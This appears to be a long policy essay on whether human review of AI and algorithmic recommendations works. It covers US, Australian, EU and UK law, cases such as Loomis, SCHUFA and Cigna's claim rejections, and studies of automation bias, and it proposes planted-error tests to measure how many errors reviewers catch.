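The consequences of an empty review depend on how the law uses review. If review exempts a product from regulation, an empty one means that nobody has examined the product. If a use of AI is lawful only with review, an organisation that fakes the review is breaking the law and can be sued. If the person affected has a right to review, an empty one leaves them with the original decision.

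| Rule | What human review does | Who first judges whether it is adequate |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Takes software out of device regulation | The developer, which need not tell the regulator |
| Australian exemption | Frees a device from registration but not from other duties | The developer, but the supplier must notify the regulator |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Can help take a system out of the high-risk class | The developer, which must document its reasoning |
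| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Is one duty among several for high-risk systems | The developer, and the organisation that uses the system |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Takes a decision outside a near-ban on automated decisions, and is a remedy for people subject to one | The organisation that decides |
| UK data protection law | Takes a decision outside a set of safeguards, or outside a near-ban if it uses health data | The organisation that decides |

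### Australia's stricter exemption

Australia's exemption most closely resembles the American one. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the country's regulator of medicines and devices, has applied it since February 2021. By May 2024 the TGA had proposed to clarify how it regulates this software, and the hospital pharmacists' society SHPA (2024) was among the respondents. An amendment to give "greater clarity about when the exemption applies" took effect on 1 November 2026, according to a notice listed with the TGA's *Updated classification rules for certain combination products*.

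The TGA's *Understanding clinical decision support system software regulation* sets out three conditions that software had to meet before the amendment. Its sole purpose had to be to provide or support a recommendation to a health professional. It could not directly process or analyse a medical image or a signal from another device, and its manufacturer could not intend it to replace the professional's clinical judgement.

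Those conditions don't mention reviewing the basis of a recommendation, but the TGA interprets them to require it. Under its guidance, software replaces clinical judgement if the professional cannot independently verify the information it provides. The software must reference the logic, guidelines or evidence behind every recommendation, and it "cannot use proprietary analysis or AI to generate recommendations". The TGA's conditions are worded more vaguely than the FDA's, but its guidance excludes opaque software, which the FDA has never done.

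A flat exclusion of AI is easy to apply but too broad. The TGA points out that software can be opaque without any machine learning. Software developed with machine learning can also be easy to check. For example, a developer might use machine learning to choose five risk factors and their weights, then publish a score that a doctor can add up on paper. That score would be no harder to check than the tonsillitis score that the TGA gives as an example of exempt software. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the "technology-agnostic approach" that TGA (2026) promised to keep in its review of AI regulation.

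Two of the TGA's other examples show how much its rule differs from the American one. An emergency department module that lists treatments for severe asthma from the published national handbook is exempt. A doctor treating life-threatening asthma has very little time to read a handbook, so the FDA might well call the decision time-critical. A module that diagnoses diabetes from blood test results is not exempt, because it gives a diagnosis, even though an endocrinologist could check that diagnosis against published thresholds in a few seconds. Like the FDA in 2022, the TGA is partly regulating the form of the output.

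The bigger difference is that software that qualifies for the exemption in Australia remains a device. The supplier must notify the TGA within 30 working days of first supplying it, report adverse events, and follow the advertising rules. The software must still meet the general principles for safety and performance, and the TGA can order a recall. Because suppliers must notify it, the TGA has a list of products whose developers claim the exemption and can check them, while the FDA has no such list. In a TGA presentation, *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, Harradine (2026) announced a systematic review of these products and noted that many software devices still broke the rules despite long transition periods.

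These remaining duties matter most for errors that a reviewer has no chance to catch. Prictor describes software at a large Korean hospital that was supposed to warn about or block dangerous doses. Nine orders above the maximum dose still went through because of a mistake in the program. A duty to report harm at least gives the regulator a chance to find the pattern. Even so, Mukherjee, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Light Coding System for Engaging With AI in Surgery*, warned surgeons that because exempt software gets lighter oversight, they need to be more proactive about managing the risk themselves.

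### The EU AI Act

European device law has no equivalent exemption. Van Laere and colleagues concluded that a drug-interaction checker that is exempt in the United States belongs at least to class IIa in the EU. An independent body must therefore assess it before sale. If such a device uses AI, this requirement generally also makes it high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

The Act puts other systems in that class because of their use. The uses include screening job applicants, marking exams, scoring people's credit, triaging emergency patients and helping judges. Article 6(3) lets a system out again if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". At least one of four descriptions must also fit the system:

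- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment "without proper human review";
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Only the third of these explicitly mentions human review. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that looks back over a teacher's marks and flags any that depart from the teacher's usual pattern. The teacher has marked every essay before the software runs, so its output cannot have influenced those marks. In the American test, the recommendation normally comes first and the doctor reacts to it. The European order is better, given the evidence that physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its answer before forming their own view. However, the Act does not define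 "proper" human review, and a busy teacher who receives 40 flags may accept them without checking.

The exemption never applies to a system on the list of high-risk uses if it profiles people, which means processing their personal data automatically to evaluate something about them, such as their health, reliability or likely behaviour. This rules out nearly every individual risk score. For example, software that predicts which defendants will reoffend stays high-risk even if the developer adds a human reviewer.

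Article 14 uses human oversight in the opposite way, as an extra requirement for systems that stay in the high-risk class. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act explicitly names. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Article 26 does not list time as a separate requirement, though "support" could include it.

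One provision goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This guards against one inattentive reviewer but is less effective against a bad photograph. If a blurred image resembles the wrong man closely enough to mislead the software, it may well mislead both reviewers too.

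Like the US test, Article 14 mostly concerns what the design allows overseers to do, so a developer can comply even if they later catch nothing. But the developer must also manage risks, test for accuracy, control data quality and keep logs, so some protection remains if human review catches nothing. These other protections are weaker than they sound, because the developer assesses its own compliance for most of the listed uses.

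The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). No enforcement decisions yet show what a regulator would accept as effective oversight.

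### Credit scores in the European courts

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

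Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A lender that lets software refuse loans therefore needs one of the article's three exceptions, but it may not need one if an employee approves each refusal. This gives organisations a reason to have employees approve decisions without reviewing them.

The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to banks. A bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its methods in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision, but the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient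 "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

The US exemption depends on the developer's intent, but the Court looked at how banks use the score. By the same reasoning, a company's readmission score would count as the decision if hospitals nearly always kept patients in when the score was high, regardless of any statement about professional judgement on the label.

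As with the suicide-risk chatbot, frequent agreement alone does not prove heavy reliance. The stronger evidence in the SCHUFA case is that the bank had little to review. It had the score but not the weights used to calculate it, and no published standard gives the right probability for a particular borrower. The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how the score worked.

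In February 2025, the Court ruled on how automated decisions must be explained. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the company that assessed her credit must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the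 company's interest in secrecy.

The suggestion about different data resembles rerunning the bleeding-risk model with a typical creatinine value. It helps someone who knows that one of the inputs is wrong. If the customer learns that she would have passed with two more years at her current address, and she has lived there for six years, she has found the mistake, but she still cannot tell whether length of residence should matter that much.

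An applicant has better evidence about herself than any loan officer, and more reason to look for errors. A right to contest a decision uses both, but it only helps people who complain, and many won't bother over a €10 phone contract or won't know that software was involved.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK inherited Article 22 of the GDPR but replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

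In its guidance on AI and data protection, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already set out much of what the phrase should mean. Reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh it up rather than apply it routinely or give it a token check, and they should look at all the input data and take other factors into account. Requiring reviewers to consider other factors comes close to requiring independent evidence, because a reviewer who uses only the information the software used will struggle to notice what it missed.

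The definition became more explicit, but failing to meet it now has milder consequences. An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it informs people, hears their objections, and lets them obtain human intervention and contest the result. A lender whose reviewer approves everything must therefore offer those safeguards, but it can keep making decisions this way. Lenders may be more honest as a result, since they have less reason to pretend that a person decided. The old near-ban largely remains for decisions that use health data, so organisations making those decisions still have a reason to pretend.

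### A judge with a secret risk score

*State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, shows why judges may not be able to review a recommendation adequately, even though they are independent, highly educated and used to weighing evidence, and hear arguments from both sides.

Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a formula for predicting reoffending, which rated him high risk on every scale. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS kept the formula secret, so he could not check the scores' accuracy.

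The court ruled against him, pointing out that he could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score. It accepted that neither he nor the judge could see how the formula weighted them. But it held that judges could consider the score as long as it did not determine the sentence, and that they must explain the factors that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin, and that some studies suggest it may rate minority defendants as riskier than they are.

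This applies the justification reading of "rely primarily" to prison sentences. The judge may use the score if the sentence can be defended without it. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the score. That claim is very hard to disprove, because the legitimate reasons for a sentence include the gravity of the offence, the defendant's character and the need to protect the public. A judge who has seen a "high risk" score can use these reasons to support a long sentence in almost any serious case.

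The trial judge described the COMPAS score as corroborating other findings. But corroboration adds information only if it rests on separate evidence. If the judge considers Loomis dangerous because of his criminal record, and COMPAS rates him as dangerous largely because of the same record, a judge who treats the score as corroboration counts the record twice. Because the weights are secret, the judge cannot know how much of the score repeats evidence already considered.

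The warnings, like a validation study, are about the score in general, so a judge cannot use them to tell whether Loomis's score is wrong. A doctor who doubts a dose can check the drug label, but no such reference exists for Loomis's chance of committing another crime.

### An insurer's reviewer

The insurance example is almost the reverse, because the reviewer could check everything. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong for ProPublica, describes a system that the American health insurer Cigna used for certain tests and procedures. The system compared the procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two did not match, it sent the claim to a company doctor for rejection. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2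 seconds on each.

That is about 100 hours of doctors' time for 300,000 decisions. Spending even three minutes on each would have taken 15,000 hours. Cigna objected that the system was simple sorting software and not AI, that it sped up payment, and that patients had already received the care in question. The first point is probably right, and it makes the example more interesting because the software was a lookup list, about as transparent as software can be. The reviewers were licensed doctors who could have opened the medical records. But in the earlier formula, a doctor who approves every recommendation has a detection rate of zero, however transparent the software is.

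The doctors' employer also saved money when the doctors agreed with the software. A hospital doctor may be just as rushed, but has a duty to the patient and usually gains nothing from accepting a wrong dose. When an insurer's reviewer opens the file, the company pays for the reviewer's time and may then have to pay the claim.

Reviewers may also get little feedback on their mistakes. A lawsuit filed in 2023 against another insurer, UnitedHealth, alleges that the company used predictions of how long patients would need nursing care to cut off payment early. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and they won about 90% of their appeals. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it isn't the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if so few patients appeal, a reviewer could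 make thousands of wrong decisions and learn about only a handful.

California responded with a law, in force since January 2025, that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Any AI tool involved must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only group data. Requiring relevant competence is better than requiring only a licence, but it would still allow a competent doctor to spend 1.2 seconds on a case.

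### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is a well-known argument against requiring people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green examined 41 policies from around the world that call for such oversight, and he objects to all of them. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

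Policies that require human oversight of government algorithms have two problems. First, people cannot do what the policies ask. They defer to bad advice and override good advice, and explanations do not reliably help them avoid either mistake. Second, the policies do harm as a result, because a government can adopt an algorithm with known faults by promising that an official will catch its mistakes. The promise reassures the public, the vendor can blame the official, and nobody has to show that the algorithm was fit for use.

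*Loomis* fits this argument closely. The court listed serious doubts about COMPAS but allowed its use because it trusted judges to discount a score whose calculation they could not examine.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could compare the score with what the caller had said and with the family's records. The study was observational and does not show that screeners caught most of the errors, but it does show that the first step, "people cannot oversee algorithms", is too general.

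Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list others, including giving reasons, treating the affected person with dignity, slowing a process down and taking responsibility. Someone who has lost a benefit may reasonably want to explain the situation to an official even if the official is no more accurate than the software. This is a good defence of a right to human intervention, but it does not justify an exemption like the American one, which lets software skip the regulator's examination because a professional can question its recommendations.

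The second step of Green's argument is strongest where human review is a reason to skip other checks, as in the US exemption. It is weaker against Article 14 of the AI Act, because the other duties remain even if the overseer is useless, though a regulator could still take too much reassurance from the overseer's presence.

His proposal would keep people involved, but before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case. For a controversial sentencing tool, this seems clearly better than a page of warnings. It would be unmanageable for 500 small hospital tools, but the evidence requirement could be kept without public approval.

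### What the test borrows from medicine

When Congress relied on doctors to check software, it was also relying on several things that doctors usually have and other reviewers often lack.

Licensed expertise is the most visible factor, but Cigna's doctors had licences, so a licence alone does not ensure independent review. Expertise helps when it enables the reviewer to make the particular judgement in question. A judge, for example, is an expert in law but has no special training in forecasting crime.

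*Shared evidence* means published material, such as drug labels, guidelines and trials, that the reviewer can consult without trusting the software. It matters most when the reviewer cannot see how the model works.

A doctor with access to the patient can find facts that never reached the software, such as how a headache began. The Allegheny screeners similarly had what the caller told them, but loan officers seldom have anything beyond the application.

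A reviewer learns from *later feedback* where the software tends to fail. This feedback is incomplete even in medicine, since most patients on too low a dose of apixaban will not have a stroke in a given year. It is worse in sentencing and lending, because a judge never learns whether someone in prison would have reoffended if free, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

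| Reviewer | Relevant expertise | Shared evidence | Access to the person | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor checking an apixaban dose | Yes | The drug label | Yes | Some |
| Judge with a COMPAS score | In law, not in prediction | None for the individual's risk | Yes, in court | Only about people who are released |
| Insurer's doctor | Sometimes | Guidelines and coverage rules | The record, if opened | Mostly from the few who appeal |
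| Loan officer with a credit score | Little | None for the individual's risk | Usually just the application | Only about loans that the bank grants |
| Child-abuse call screener | Some | Partial | The call and family records | Some |

The insurer's doctor does quite well in this table, but the table's four features only make it possible to catch errors. The reviewer also needs time and a reason to try. In medicine, the doctor's duty to the patient normally provides that reason, so the statute did not need to mention it.

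The test is therefore a poor general rule for overseeing AI. It could work in other fields for some outputs. For example, an accountant can check a calculation of tax due under a published rate against the rules and the client's receipts. The test is of little use for predictions of what one person will do, even when the reviewer is a judge. Some medical software, such as the opaque readmission score, is closer to COMPAS than to the apixaban rule.

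## How to design and test a genuine review

Expertise, time and access to the patient make a careful review possible, but they don't guarantee that the reviewer catches mistakes. A genuine review is more usefully defined by its effect. Under ordinary working conditions, the reviewer must catch enough wrong recommendations without overturning too many right ones. At a minimum, the review must meet the earlier condition of removing more errors than it adds.

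The FDA's test mostly concerns what the developer discloses. A developer can pass it with documents that no doctor opens and that doctors may not want. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked 19 hospital physicians what they would consider when AI advised them about a blood transfusion. Fifteen wanted to see the patient information the model had used. Only three wanted to know how its developers had built it, and only three wanted its performance figures, although both are prominent in the FDA's advice.

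Good explanations can fail this test too. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness from its utility, which is whether it helps people achieve their goal. A reviewer's goal is to catch errors. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, treat suspecting an answer, checking it and deciding whether to rely on it as separate steps. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured suspicion. A developer whose users miss errors needs to know which step failed, because a doctor who never suspected an error needs different help from one who checked and missed it.

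### Deciding before the software answers

One way to prevent anchoring is to make doctors record their own decision before the software shows its recommendation. They can still learn from the advice afterwards. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists diagnosed cases alone and then saw an AI's suggestions. Individual doctors corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, though they sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports that nine primary care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time unassisted and 70.0% after reviewing AI recommendations. Unassisted, they fell short mostly by leaving out tests, treatments or safety checks. They did not accept every recommendation, and one rejected advice to start thyroid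 medication before a confirmatory test.

Those results mainly show software correcting doctors. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment on whether the same approach helps people correct software. The experiment tested *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting users so that they have to think before they go on. Some participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. The 199 participants, all members of the public, looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

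When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 27% of the time with cognitive forcing, compared with 8% when the suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately. Forcing reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But it recovered only part of the lost accuracy, since participants who had no AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals.

Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference, and participants were right 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. The two sets of figures imply that they rejected about 33% of the AI's right suggestions with forcing and 28% without it. That increase could be chance, but if it is real, forcing would do more harm than good with a more accurate AI. If the AI were wrong only 10% of the time, catching another 19% of its errors would prevent about 2 mistakes per 100 meals, but rejecting another 5%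 of its right suggestions would add more than 4.

The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from one another, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay. But a 30-second delay on each of 60 recommendations adds up to half an hour, which was all the review time the doctor in the earlier example had. Deciding first also anchors reviewers to their own initial answer instead of the AI's. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment with non-experts in which people who had already decided were less likely to accept the AI's advice when they had less time. In another, also with non-experts, giving the advice first led to faster answers with similar accuracy under time pressure.

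A doctor using a language model may type a provisional diagnosis into the same chat that will produce the advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this can influence the advice for better or worse. In one of its workflows, the model ranks the possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each, before inviting the doctor to share an assessment. Software that makes doctors decide first should hide their answer from the model until the model has produced its own.

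A forcing function can also be a question. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people, who did writing tasks in which an AI proposed a plan and a draft. Questions about the plan's unstated assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Other participants were asked what would happen if a step in the plan changed. They found these questions more helpful, but the questions were less effective at reducing over-reliance. Asking both kinds may have been worse than asking one. Nobody has shown that this carries over to medicine, but the apixaban software could ask the doctor what the dose assumes about the patient. The doctor might then remember that the patient was dehydrated when the laboratory measured the creatinine.

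### Information without a recommendation

Software can also leave out the recommendation. It might list the evidence for and against each option, an approach researchers call *evaluative AI*, or just organise the patient's data. The doctor then has no recommendation to copy, though the software can still mislead by emphasising the wrong finding.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested a display of this kind for treating badly injured children. They first showed physicians early designs, including one that separated the findings for and against an intervention. Several physicians preferred a layout that highlighted abnormal values and changes over time. The experiment then compared decisions made with no AI, with the final information display, and with that display plus a recommendation. Each clinician heard 12 short case reports based on real patients and had 30 seconds after each report to finish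 deciding whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The analysis covered 816 decisions by 34 clinicians.

Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high as with no AI, a difference that could easily be chance (0.79 to 1.98). The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that information alone is enough. It also does not show that withholding the recommendation was worse, because the difference between the two displays could be chance too. Neither display made clinicians slower.

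A quarter of the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers put these errors in borderline cases to make them look realistic. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and reached the right answer in 36 of them, a detection rate of 51%. They saw a right recommendation in 203 decisions and gave a wrong answer in 69, a wrongful override rate of 34%. Across all these decisions, about 39% were wrong or unfinished, compared with 26% if the clinicians had accepted every recommendation they saw.

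However, "detection" overstates what happened. In 29 of the 36 cases, the clinician had chosen the right answer before the recommendation appeared and kept it. Similarly, in most of the wrongful overrides, clinicians kept a wrong answer they had already chosen. In about a third of the decisions, clinicians moved on before seeing the recommendation.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the recommendations. Of the answers clinicians settled on while the case report was still playing, 64% were right in cases that would end with a recommendation and 55% were right in cases with information alone. The two displays were identical up to that point, and too few clinicians changed their answers afterwards to explain the gap. Chance or the mix of cases may account for part of it.

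Withholding the answer may also help people learn. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an online nutrition study in which people who saw an AI's explanation without its recommendation learned more than people with no AI, while people who received a recommendation after deciding did not. If this holds for doctors, software that withholds its answer might help them keep the skills they need for review, even if it improves their current decisions less.

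### Making a check cheap

Checking works best when it takes less effort than doing the task again, as with the three apixaban thresholds. According to Blanchard and colleagues, sources and visible inconsistencies reduce reliance on wrong answers, partly because they make checking easier. Explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's answer. They asked 208 members of the public to assess eight factual claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false and two passages of evidence they could open with a click. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

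Nearly two-thirds of the participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. The easy access probably helped, but these participants also had up to five minutes per claim and nothing else to do. The experiment had no group without evidence, so we cannot tell whether the passages caused people to reject wrong verdicts. Participants also lost nothing by asking for more research, whereas a doctor who rejects a dose has to choose another.

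Written explanations did not noticeably change how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but they did reduce checking. Participants without an explanation opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for those who had one. Checking less saves time when the explanation is accurate, but when it is wrong, readers are less likely to see the passage that would reveal the error.

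The pilot sessions suggest an even simpler design. Warren and colleagues first asked participants whether each claim was true, and found that participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question because they wanted to study how people used the AI, but a regulator who wants independent judgment might prefer the original question.

Checks that take little effort do not always produce better decisions. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested software that shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and lets doctors explore the measurements behind it. The sixteen kidney and pregnancy specialists and trainees who used it reported less mental effort and more confidence. Cases took an average of 118 seconds with the software and 113 without it. Senior clinicians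 took 132 seconds with it and 114 without, apparently because they spent longer inspecting the data.

The accuracy results come from only eight clinicians. Their overall score rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, which could easily be chance, but the score of the three junior clinicians among them fell from 73% to 60%. The model alone was right on 80% of the test cases. Three people are too few to show that the software harms beginners, but the results are a reason not to treat confidence and ease of use as signs of a good review.

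### Showing uncertainty

An uncertainty display should help the reviewer choose which recommendations to check. This only works if the AI is right more often when it states higher certainty. Warren and colleagues deliberately made the AI's stated certainty unrelated to whether it was right. Participants still used its verdict 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. A developer that displays "90% certain" should therefore have to show that such recommendations are right about 90% of the time.

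Explaining the uncertainty in words did not clearly help either. Participants used 32% of the wrong verdicts when the software explained its doubts, compared with 36% when it gave no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants found the explanations confusing. Buçinca and colleagues likewise found no reliable benefit from adding a confidence figure when the AI was unsure.

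General warnings are even less effective. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Such a notice applies equally to every recommendation, so it doesn't give a doctor anything specific to check. Describing where an AI tends to fail worked better and improved error detection in three kinds of task. For example, a doctor who is told that an AI is often wrong for patients on dialysis can check its recommendations for those patients more closely.

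### How to run a planted-error test

None of these designs works reliably enough for a developer to assume that it will work in a new product. A planted-error test measures the result directly by inserting known errors into a reviewer's work. Airport X-ray systems do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to scans of real bags. For software that recommends drug doses, a hospital could run the test like this:

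1. *Set the pass mark first.* The hospital decides what detection rate it needs and how many wrongful overrides it can tolerate. A missed allergy should count for more than a second-best choice of tablet.
2. *Choose realistic errors.* The best source is the software's own past mistakes, including wrong inputs, misapplied rules and missing warnings. A dose 100 times too high would make the reviewers look better than they are. Using only borderline cases would make them look worse.
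3. *Hide the errors in normal work.* Doctors know that tests take place but not when. If 20 doctors each review 60 recommendations a day, planting errors in 1% of them gives 60 errors in five days. A higher rate would be quicker, but it would also alert the doctors.
4. *Protect patients.* The software blocks any order based on a planted error, reveals the error as soon as the doctor signs, and asks for a new decision. A pharmacist with a list of the planted errors watches in case the block fails. The hospital gets ethical approval and leaves urgent decisions out. For work that doctors do from a queue, such as repeat prescriptions, it can use fictional patients.
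5. *Record both kinds of mistake.* A planted error counts as caught only if the doctor's final decision is right. Experts also judge the ordinary recommendations that doctors rejected, without knowing which answer came from the software. Logs of the time spent and the sources opened help to explain the misses.
6. *Repeat the test after updates.* A new model may make different errors, and a new screen may hide a source. The hospital should also repeat the test if the workload changes or another group of staff starts using the software.

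A developer will usually want to start with a simulation because it cannot hurt anyone. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes an experiment in which 38 intensive-care physicians each spent about an hour working with AI advice in a physical simulation facility. Simulation can show whether doctors are able to catch errors, but it is less good at showing whether they still do so at the end of a long shift.

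Hospitals should not use the results to punish individual doctors. A doctor who could lose a job over one missed error would have good reason to reject anything doubtful, and the wrongful override rate would rise.

### Reading the results

Suppose the doctors catch 18 of the 60 planted errors. The detection rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 43%. That is precise enough to rule out a good review, but not to compare two similar designs. If the hospital looks separately at 20 serious errors, of which doctors caught six, the rate is still 30%, but the interval widens to between about 15% and 52%. Both intervals assume that doctors catch or miss each error independently. If two of the doctors approve everything, that assumption fails and the true uncertainty is larger.

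If the doctors catch all 60 planted errors, their true miss rate is probably below 5%, because at a 5% miss rate they would have only about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of catching them all. For a larger number of errors, *n*, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. Showing that doctors miss fewer than 1% would therefore take about 300 planted errors with no misses.

The same test can also estimate how many real errors the software made. Suppose that doctors rejected 66 of the other 5,940 recommendations that week. The experts decide that 36 of those rejections corrected a real error and that the other 30 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If the doctors catch 30% of real errors, as they did of planted ones, the 36 they caught came from a total of about 120:

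real errors ≈ real errors caught / detection rate = 36 / 0.30 = 120

The doctors therefore missed about 84 errors and added 30, so a week of review by 20 doctors reduced the number of errors only from about 120 to 114. The estimate of 120 is rough, since detection rates of 20% and 43% would imply 180 and 84 real errors. It also assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. If they are harder, the software made more than 120.

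### Why the override rate is not enough

Hospitals can measure how often doctors reject recommendations without planting anything, but the number means little alone. If doctors never reject a recommendation, the software may be perfect or the doctors may be approving everything. A low rate above zero is just as ambiguous. In each of these cases, doctors reject 20 of 1,000 recommendations:

| | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review |
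|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewer | 150 | 20 | 0 | 130 |
| Good software, poor reviewer | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

The override rate is 2% each time. A planted-error test would separate the three, because the detection rates are 100%, 13% and 0%.

A high override rate doesn't by itself show whether users are reviewing recommendations carefully. Doctors who reject 90% of drug-interaction warnings may be careless, or most of the warnings may be irrelevant. A falling rate could mean that an update improved the software or that users stopped paying attention. The hospital can tell which by checking whether the detection rate, the share of incorrect recommendations that users catch, also fell.

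Even counting overrides is difficult. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use AI recommendations for treating sepsis with fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Explanations increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI but did not seem to change how often they followed it. Many accepted one part of a recommendation and changed or delayed another. A system that records only "accept" or "reject" would misclassify these decisions, and the part the clinician changed may be the part that mattered. A planted-error test should therefore score the final decision.

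### What a stricter criterion would require

The closest the FDA comes to a test of effect is its remark that some developers may need usability testing. Ordinary usability testing would not be enough, because it can show that doctors find the sources, understand the screen and like the product without showing that they notice a wrong dose. Users may even prefer what works less well. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment tended to prefer and trust the AI more when they did worse on its wrong suggestions, and those in Ghosh and colleagues' study favoured the less effective questions.

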